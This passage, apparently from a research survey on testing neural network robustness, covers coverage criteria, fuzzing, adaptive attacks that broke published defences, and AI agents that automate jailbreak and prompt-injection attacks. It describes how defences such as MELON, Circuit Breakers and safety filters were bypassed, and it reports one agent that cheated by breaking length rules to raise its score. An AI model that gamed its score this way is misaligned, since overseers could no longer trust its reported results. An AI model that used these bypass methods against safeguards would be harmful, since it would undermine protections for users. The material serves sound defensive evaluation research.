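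Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 after +10 and −10 are added. If +10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100 because +5 and −5 are ignored. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of six combinations of model and dataset. The gap between the highest and lowest score ranged from 0.84% to 10.42% across the combinations.

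A swing of 10% could easily reverse a close comparison, such as one between this month's tests and last month's, but it would not overturn the comparison with shuffled reviews, where the real reviews scored almost ten times as high as the next set. NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester can't tell from a score of 1,280 whether to stop or continue. The criterion is supposed to reflect every layer, but the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

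They also dispute the way Yuan and colleagues evaluated it. Copies of 100 images look repetitive to a person, but may still produce varied neuron outputs. In one check on small photographs, sets built from 100 randomly chosen images produced a distribution of neuron outputs close to that of the full test set, while sets built from 100 similar images did not. A set full of attacks also need not have high coverage, since a few edge cases can expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested.

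### Errors compared with noise

Many earlier studies showed that adding adversarial examples to a set of tests raises its coverage, and researchers took this as a sign that the criteria respond to errors. But adding almost anything new can raise coverage, so the increase might only reflect novelty. In October 2026, Ren and colleagues separated these two explanations in a study of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

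They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. From these they made two sets of altered texts, equal in size and with similar changes to letters and words. The model misclassified the texts in the first set but still classified those in the second correctly. If coverage responds to errors, the first set should raise it much more than the second.

On average, the errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless noise did, although the results section also gives 0.28%. For models that work like GPT-2 and LLaMA, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and 21.6 with the noise. In the same models, the difference was larger for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, which rose by 4.1 points with the errors and 1.9 with the noise. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but most were too small to help a tester tell from a coverage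 figure alone whether the tests include anything that breaks the model.

The criteria did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made from altered copies of a few of them, much as Yuan and colleagues had done. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations. When sets differed in how evenly they represented different categories, coverage ranked them correctly in 30 of 33. Most of the failures occurred at low thresholds, where coverage was already close to 100%, and with NLC and its order-dependent version.

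The objection that copies may look varied to a network also applies to the 26. The result for categories is safer, but a tester with labelled data can count the labels instead. Coverage is more useful before anyone has labelled the data. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts to send to human annotators when there is money for only some of them.

The results were similar across models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. Much larger models remain untested, partly because calculating coverage takes more computation as the number of neurons grows.

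### Fuzzing with coverage as a guide

Coverage has another use in software testing, which doesn't require it to be a good final grade. A fuzzer uses it to decide which inputs to keep working on. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, describe the usual parts: a collection of starting inputs, a scheduler that picks one, a program that mutates it, and instruments that record what the mutated input makes the software do. The version that Ren and colleagues built for text classifiers works like this:

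1. Put 1,000 ordinary texts in a queue.
2. Take the next text and make several altered copies, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense.
3. Run the model on the copies and record both its answers and its neuron outputs.
4. If the answer has changed, save the copy as a failure.
5. If the answer is the same but coverage has risen, add the copy to the queue so that later rounds can alter it further.
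6. Otherwise discard it. Stop after 10,000 copies.

Fuzzing is powerful for ordinary programs because of the fifth step. Suppose the postage program crashes only if a parcel is heavy, insured and going abroad, and that one mutation in 1,000 satisfies any given condition. A fuzzer that starts afresh every time needs about a billion attempts to satisfy all three. If each condition opens a new branch of the code, a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the input that satisfies the first condition, mutates it to satisfy the second, then does the same for the third, which takes about 3,000 attempts in total.

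Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow brought this loop to neural networks with TensorFuzz in 2018. They counted an input as new if the network's activations lay more than a set distance from those of the inputs already kept. They used TensorFuzz to look for rare numerical errors and for disagreements between a network and a copy that stored its numbers less precisely. DeepHunter later used criteria such as k-multisection coverage, and it altered images in nine ways, including changing their brightness, rotating them and blurring them.

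For this to work on a classifier, an input that activates a new neuron has to be a step towards a misclassification. It would be if faults had locations, as the fourth premise of the analogy assumes, but the evidence for this is poor. Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with two attacks that follow the model's gradient, and the gradient attacks produced a significantly higher rate of misclassified images (p < 0.001). They also cite an experiment in which Harel-Canada and colleagues made a gradient attack favour inputs with higher neuron coverage, and the attack got worse at finding adversarial examples.

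DeepHunter did find different kinds of failures from the gradient attacks. Retraining a model on images from the gradient attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the others. The failures remained even when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes of brightness, contrast and individual pixels, so rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks cannot produce, do not fully explain the difference. A tester therefore has reason to use both methods. DeepHunter may not need coverage to find these failures, because random alterations might find them too.

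Ren and colleagues compared guided and random fuzzing on text. Each run produced 10,000 altered texts:

| Guide | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Strong activation coverage counts only outputs above the training range. Neuron coverage on its own added 15 failures, which could easily be due to chance. The three criteria together raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this figure, but its introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match the results.

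The increase from 1,589 to 2,045 is 29%, which a tester might well want, though Ren and colleagues call it slight. However, they report that the combined run took about 265 seconds and give no time for the random one. If random fuzzing is much faster, a tester could use the time saved to try more texts and might find just as many failures.

### What replaces coverage in a language model

To test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, fuzzers mutate the text around a request and search for a version that the model answers. Most of these fuzzers don't use coverage. Instead, a judge decides whether each reply is harmful, and the fuzzer keeps the versions that drew harmful replies.

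Xu and colleagues describe two problems with this. First, writing a full reply takes much more computing than reading a prompt. Second, a well-trained model refuses nearly everything, so the results rarely distinguish a version that nearly worked from one that was hopeless. The postage fuzzer has the same problem without coverage, because it gets no useful feedback until all three conditions hold.

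The fuzzer NeuronFuzz (August 2026) gets its feedback from inside the model. Some neurons respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. A small classifier combines their outputs into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the model represents a request as harmful, and the fuzzer favours versions of the request that lower this score. The score is available as soon as the model has read the prompt, so the fuzzer doesn't have to wait for a reply at every step.

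On five models whose internals the researchers could read, NeuronFuzz found jailbreaks at rates of 76% to 100%, up to 48 percentage points above the methods they compared it with. The same prompts had an average success rate of 44.1% on six commercial models whose internals were hidden.

NeuronFuzz is more like a gradient attack than a coverage measure, and it even uses gradients to choose which parts of a prompt to change. Its score indicates whether an input is getting closer to a failure, which neuron coverage could not do, but it does not measure how much of the model the tests have examined. A line counter can show that 8% of a program remains untested. If NeuronFuzz finds no jailbreak, the tester has no such estimate of what the search left out, including any failure that does not register in the neurons used for the score.

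## Attacks designed for the defence under test

When a search such as NeuronFuzz finds no failure, either the model is robust or the search was wrong for that model. The search is more suspect when the developer has added a defence, because most standard attacks were built for undefended models. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes against the defence under test.

A fixed test suite, meaning a set of inputs saved from earlier attacks, cannot adapt to the model being tested. A strong generic attack searches for new inputs for each model but takes no account of how the defence works. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much adaptation matters in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One defence they tested was a classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers had made adversarial examples for an ordinary classifier, then retrained it with an eleventh class,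 "adversarial", alongside the ten digits. Carlini and Wagner ran a strong attack on the ordinary classifier and gave the results to the retrained one, which caught 98.5% of them because it had learned to recognise what the attack produced against a different model. When they ran the same attack directly on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to grow by only about 10%.

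### Searching with the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers solve one optimisation problem. Given an image x with the right label y, they look for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here L is a loss that grows as the model f does worse, d is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. The usual distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. For small colour photographs, researchers often set ε to 8/255, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

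Even a tiny photograph, 32 pixels square, contains 3,072 such values, so the tester can't try every combination. The gradient of the loss shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss, repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(f(xᵢ), y)))

The sign is +1 or −1 for each value, α is the step size, and Proj moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 3. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which Proj moves back to 108. Testers usually run the search several times from random starting points, because one run can get stuck where the loss is fairly high but the model's answer is still right.

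### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust. It can happen by accident, simply through rounding. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with exponentials. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the probability of the first is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. If we multiply both scores by 1,000, the model makes the same decisions, so it is just as easy to fool. But the probability of the first class now differs from 1 by about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The computed loss is then flat, so its gradient is zero and the attack cannot move from its starting point.

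Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published classifier. The classifier was correct on 81.3% of unaltered photographs and on 79.7% under a gradient attack that used the cross-entropy loss. They replaced that loss with a ratio of differences between scores, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. With the new loss, accuracy under attack fell to 44.5%.

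Other defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and develops a way around each.

| What the defence does | Why the search fails | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a step that has no usable gradient, such as some filters that clean up the image | The gradient is missing or wrong | Run the real step, but compute the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced it |
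| Changes the image or the network at random | One gradient reflects only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Passes the image through a very long chain of computation | The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | Restate the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

The approximation in the first row can be very crude. If a filter returns an image close to its input, the attacker can often treat the filter as if it changed nothing, but only when computing the gradient.

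### How published defences fell

The ten defences that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 were all detectors, which reject a suspicious image instead of trying to classify it correctly. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. Against attacks designed to evade them, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

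The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly, and in four cases the accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

One of the two that did not rely on masking was adversarial training, in which the developer runs the projected gradient search during training and teaches the model to classify the results correctly. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

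minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)], with every δ inside the budget

Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs under attack, and the attacks did not refute its developers' claims. Athalye and colleagues noted that it was hard to apply to large collections of photographs and gave only limited protection when the attacker used a different measure of distance from the one used in training.

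Almost none of the defences examined in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack from their own developers, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen from leading conferences to represent different ideas. They broke all thirteen with well-known techniques. Three cases show what the developers had missed.

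The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps and its gradient is valid only in a minute region. The developers intended this, and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the model weaker.

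In another defence, a group of classifiers each answered a different yes-or-no question about the image, and their combined answers formed a code for the class. Its reported accuracy was 57%. In the source code, the researchers found redundant logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing them and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes five times brought it below 5%.

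The third case was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked whether the class scores shifted suspiciously. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the model misclassifies either with abnormally high confidence or by a narrow margin, and the detector could catch both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image of another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The earlier attacks had failed because they optimised the wrong objective, so a better gradient would not have helped.

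Many of the developers had reused attacks adapted to earlier defences. Such attacks are generic when used against a new defence, even if the developers call them adaptive.

### A standard suite of attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A month later, Croce and Hein published a partial alternative, AutoAttack, which anyone can run without choosing settings. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a scale-invariant loss. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

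Combining attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. On one classifier, the cross-entropy attack left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the attack with the other loss reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models that had no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

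It also changed which models looked best. Of 25 classifiers of small colour photographs tested at the same budget, the one with the highest reported robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. That put it below a classifier with ordinary adversarial training, which fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack is the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by late 2022. For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. It includes the second figure because a standard suite of attacks can miss a model's weaknesses.

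AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence, for example, to 18.5%, mostly through its attack that uses no gradients. This refuted the reported figure of 52.4%, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The two tests may have used slightly different versions of the model. Croce and Hein also had to modify AutoAttack for defences with random components, by averaging 20 gradients at each step and leaving one attack out. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack.

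A suite of this kind can prevent careless mistakes in an evaluation, such as a badly chosen step size or too few kinds of attack. It also gives every model the same test, which is useful for a leaderboard. Somebody still has to read the defence to see what is unusual about it, and the suite works only where the attacker has a perturbation budget and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label.

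Adversarial training has held up better than the other ideas. The best of those 25 classifiers in 2020 used it with extra training data and correctly classified 59.53% of images under AutoAttack, against 89.69% of unaltered images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, that its robustness does not extend to other kinds of attack, and that it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. According to the paper, no current defence is satisfactory for deployed models that handle both images and text.

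### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who built defences for language models largely returned to fixed tests. They tested their defences against published collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or against an existing search algorithm run unchanged and with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve such defences with attacks tuned to each. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations.

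All their automated attacks follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to success, and uses the best to improve the next proposals. One version uses gradients to choose words. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes the candidates and is rewarded for those that score well. A third keeps a population of candidates and has a language model mutate them. People carried out the fourth kind of search, and more than 500 of them took part in an online competition.

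For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure each one had fooled the model and not just the program that scored it.

| Approach | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
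| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the same set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row. The percentages in the table are not comparable with each other because the tests used different tasks and attacks.

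Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker, as attacks on MELON show. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instruction to take them probably came from the material it read, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who didn't know this design still succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. An attacker who knew the design could search for such injections deliberately.

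The human competitors succeeded in every scenario. On the subset used to compare them with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it is a poor guide to what one tester would achieve, but it shows that a defence can survive a good automated attack and still have weaknesses that people find.

A smaller study earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), found similar results. It tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One detector flagged 61 of 100 ordinary injections, but only 1 of the adapted ones on one agent and 10 on the other.

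Zhan and colleagues point out that these rates were higher than for the same agents without a defence, one of which had followed only 9% of injections. But those injections were ordinary, whereas the attacks on the defended agents were optimised with full access to the model. An optimised attack would presumably have succeeded more than 9% of the time against the undefended agent too, so the comparison doesn't show that the defences made no difference.

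### Does only adaptive evaluation count?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence evaluated only on fixed attacks should not count as robust. Some parts of their argument are much easier to accept than others.

A security claim about a defence concerns how it performs against the strongest attack its attacker model allows, so its performance against an average attack is irrelevant. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy.

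They also assume that the attacker acts after the defender and knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, and the same objections apply. For MELON, though, hiding the design reduced the attack's success rate only from 95% to 76%.

The history above is good evidence that fixed and generic attacks often fall far short of the strongest one, since the pattern recurred in four groups of defences over eight years. The classifier with ordinary adversarial training was an exception, as AutoAttack took only three points off its reported accuracy. But nobody could have known in advance which reported figures would hold up, so such cases don't justify skipping the adaptive test.

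The weak part is the remaining assumption that a serious adaptive attempt comes close to the strongest attack. The developers of most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had made an adaptive attempt. Developers have little incentive to break their own defences, and even an honest developer may lack the skill. For example, *APEX* (2026) describes a defence for language model agents and reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0% of the time on two benchmarks. The researchers also tried an automated attack on another benchmark, but left it out of the reported adaptive tests because it did little better than the original attacks. They correctly note that this may be specific to the attack and model they used. These results don't show whether the defence is strong or the attacks were weak.

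A failed attack therefore supports a claim of robustness only as far as we trust the attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept this and write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Critics can also object to the resources these attackers have. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much it hinders attackers. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does. That is true, but few buyers of a spam filter or a chatbot expect that kind of security, and a defence that makes each attack take a day of computing would stop many attackers. The researchers also say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that these defences aren't robust, but leave open whether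 they are worth having. To settle that, a tester would have to measure the resources each attack requires.

Adaptive tests are also hard to reproduce. Nobody can rerun a competition with the same 500 people, and a second expert may miss what the first one found. This is mostly a problem when an attack fails. If it succeeds, the tester can publish the altered inputs or the program that made them, and anyone with the same model can check them. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. All but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

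Generic attacks are best used to compare models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests three Anthropic models with the same two families of automated jailbreak. The success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newest, Fable 5.1. A developer can use such a test to notice that a new version has become easier to jailbreak. The figures are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve, and a better attack might rank the models differently, as happened with the image classifiers.

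### Can AI supply the skill?

If adaptive testing depends on scarce experts, a program that could do their work would address several of these objections. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can do so. It contains 75 defences for image classifiers, of which 51 are real implementations from published research and 24 are cleaned-up versions from a self-study course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defence's code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It breaks the defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its normal level.

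Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 9 of the 51 real defences, or 6 by another count in the same paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the exercises, with 13, and better on the real ones, with 11. Carlini and colleagues had split the job into four steps, so they could see where the agents got stuck. This is how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the real defences:

| Step | Defences that reached it |
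|---|---|
| Run the defended model in a standard form | 31 of 51 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a single gradient step work as an attack | 13 |
| Make a search of many steps work | 11 |

Half of the agent's 40 failures were ordinary programming failures at the first step, before any attack had begun. The code was often old and badly documented, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow. The later failures came in work closer to what the experts do. In one case, the agent produced a "gradient" that was just the sum of the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents never correctly worked out how to get around the masking.

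The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These scores are from 2025 models, and the evidence on newer models comes from different tasks.

The most relevant paper is *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models. Each agent had a library of more than 30 published methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a method, tested it, read the results and tried again, about 100 times. When agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked directly against a safety filter from OpenAI, their best method bypassed it on 80% of 40 new harmful requests. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5%.

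In a second experiment, the agents developed their methods on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output random strings. The researchers then used the best methods, unchanged, for prompt injection against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. These methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best older method succeeded in 82% after extensive automatic tuning.

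The researchers call this an automated form of adaptive attack and propose it as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. The label fits the first experiment, but in the second the agents never saw the defence, so their method was a very strong generic attack rather than an adaptive one. It succeeded because MetaSecAlign is a model with extra training, so a better search could exploit its gradients directly. A defence that masks gradients, like those of 2018, would have been a harder test of whether agents can adapt.

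The agents mostly combined and tuned ideas that people had published. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it was given the whole library, but 2.12 when it was given only one older method and internet access (lower is better). One agent also began to cheat when it ran out of ideas, for example by making its attack text longer than the rules allowed. This improved its score in development but not on the held-out tests, so anyone who uses agents as testers needs to keep some test cases hidden from them.

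Agents can also look for weaknesses without gradients. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), researcher agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 studied how to attack deployed coding agents. With one attempt per case, the attacks they found succeeded 47.0% of the time, against 32.8% for the best automated search. The search methods wrote their attacks with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Max. When the researcher agents used that model too, they tied with the best search on one of three benchmarks and beat it on the other two, so their advantage did not come only from a better model.

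These results contradict the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, at least where a program can score each attempt. They don't yet show that an agent can read an unfamiliar defence, guess why the earlier tests had failed and choose a new objective, as Tramèr and colleagues did thirteen times. A failed attack by an agent, like one by a person, doesn't prove that a defence is robust. But the agent's attempt is easier to repeat, because a second laboratory can give the same model the same budget and run it against every new defence, for as long as the model remains available.

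## Checking that the evaluation itself works

An attack can fail because of a bug, and the score then looks the same as if the model were robust. Software testers have the same problem when a program passes all its tests, and they address it with mutation testing. Suppose a postage program adds a surcharge for parcels of more than 20 kilograms. The tester changes "more than 20" to "20 or more" and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them used a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms, so they would also have missed this fault if a programmer had introduced it by accident. The tester repeats this with many small changes, and the share that the tests catch measures how good the tests are, even if nobody knows whether the original program was correct.

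An attack tests a model, and a tester can check the attack by planting a weakness in the model and seeing whether the attack finds it. Simpler checks only require rerunning the attack with different settings.

### What must hold between two runs

Nobody knows a model's true robust accuracy, but we often know how the results of two attacks should compare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks of this kind, which are in effect metamorphic relations for the evaluation.

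The attack success rate should rise with the perturbation budget, because every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. With an unlimited budget it should reach 100%, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to half its range can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. If a defence seems to do better, the attack is faulty.

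White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because they can use all the same information and more. If an attack without gradients succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the likely cause is gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, since averages can hide such cases. Random noise is also worth trying, with 10,000 or more samples per image. If any sample succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack could be better.

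An attack's success rate should eventually stop rising as steps are added. To check this, the tester doubles the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the first search stopped too early. With the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 on photographs, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and some defences have required a million steps of gradient descent. Hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so testers have no good reason to use fewer.

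Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, doesn't. The list also works only if people use it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) say that the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were all published after the list appeared. They blame the difficulty of applying such guidelines by hand.

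### Six indicators of a failed search

Pintor and colleagues wrote software that watches a gradient attack while it runs and reports six kinds of trouble:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies wildly close to the original image | Average over many nearby points |
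| Silent success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image doesn't | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the search stops | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in without the defence, but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

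Two of the six need a numerical threshold. For unstable predictions, the software measures the loss L₀ at the original image and the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s = 100 random points very close to it, and computes

V = min((1/s) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1)

The indicator triggers if V is at least 10%. Models with noisy gradients had values above 40% and the others were near zero, so the exact threshold hardly matters. For incomplete optimisation, the software calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps, and the indicator triggers if the share is at least 1%. For example, if the attack lowered its loss from 5.0 to 1.0, and 0.2 of that 4.0 drop came in the last ten steps, the share is 5% and the indicator triggers.

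The tester first checks the gradients on a few images and repairs them before running the full attack. Fixing transfer failure and unconstrained failure requires someone to think about the defence, and Pintor and colleagues don't claim to have automated these repairs.

A silent success occurs when an attack finds an image that fools the model but the program records a failure. This is purely a programming error. Many attack programs return only the last image of the search, so if step 30 of 50 fools the model and a later step produces an image that doesn't, the program misses the success. In the original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defence, this happened with 23% of the images. Pintor and colleagues found the error in the projected gradient attack of the four most widely used libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks.

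A good score may indicate a robust model or just a weak implementation of the attack, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) point out in the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. Developers created attack libraries partly to prevent this problem. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues promised that researchers who used their standard implementations could take high accuracy as a sign of robustness. Shared code does make results easier to compare, but it also gives all its users the same bugs. The CleverHans developers planned for this by raising the library's major version number whenever a fix changes any benchmark result, and they advise against comparing results across major versions. A newer library, SecML-Torch, includes attacks from other libraries with the known bugs fixed, according to Pintor (2025) in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine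 Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*.

To test the indicators, Pintor and colleagues reran the flawed evaluations of seven defences and two sound evaluations, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator triggered for every flawed evaluation, and none did for the sound ones. Repairing the flawed evaluations lowered the defences' robust accuracies from 32–95% to 0–9%. Other researchers had already exposed six of the seven defences. The seventh, a detector that several members of Pintor's team had helped to develop, fell from 75% to 3%.

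The highest figure after repairs was 9%, for k-winners-take-all. Two indicators were still active there, which suggested that a better attack existed. Tramèr and colleagues had in fact reduced that defence to 0.16%. The indicators also flagged the failed run in each of two comparisons between standard attacks. In the first, one version of projected gradient descent left a classifier with 99% robust accuracy when it used the cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used a scale-invariant loss. In the second, on a detector, the same two losses gave 3% and 68%.

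This record is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose most of the flawed evaluations knowing what was wrong with them, and two sound evaluations are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms. They also tried six robust classifiers from leading venues, and all six triggered the indicator for unconstrained failure. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But they checked only ten images per model, a failure on one image was enough to trigger the indicator, and they did not show that a better attack would lower the accuracy. For most of the six, the indicator triggered on two to five images, so I would treat the reliability of these evaluations as an open question rather than count them as six more shown to be flawed.

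### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, came closest to mutation testing. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one:

1. Take an image and make many slightly altered copies that stay well inside the budget, plus one or more that use all of it.
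2. Run the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, leaving everything before that layer unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the original and the inner copies, and another for the copies at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the image. The copies at the edge are within the budget and get a different answer, so there is something to find.
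5. Repeat this for many images. The test score is the share for which the attack succeeds.

A good attack should find the planted weakness close to 100% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed as often as the attack, the weakness was too easy to find and the test can't show whether the attack is good. If the weakness is too well hidden, even a good attack may fail. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random changes do much worse.

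Defences that reject suspicious images need two tests. In one, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts. The other reverses the goal, so the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test but is unlikely to pass both.

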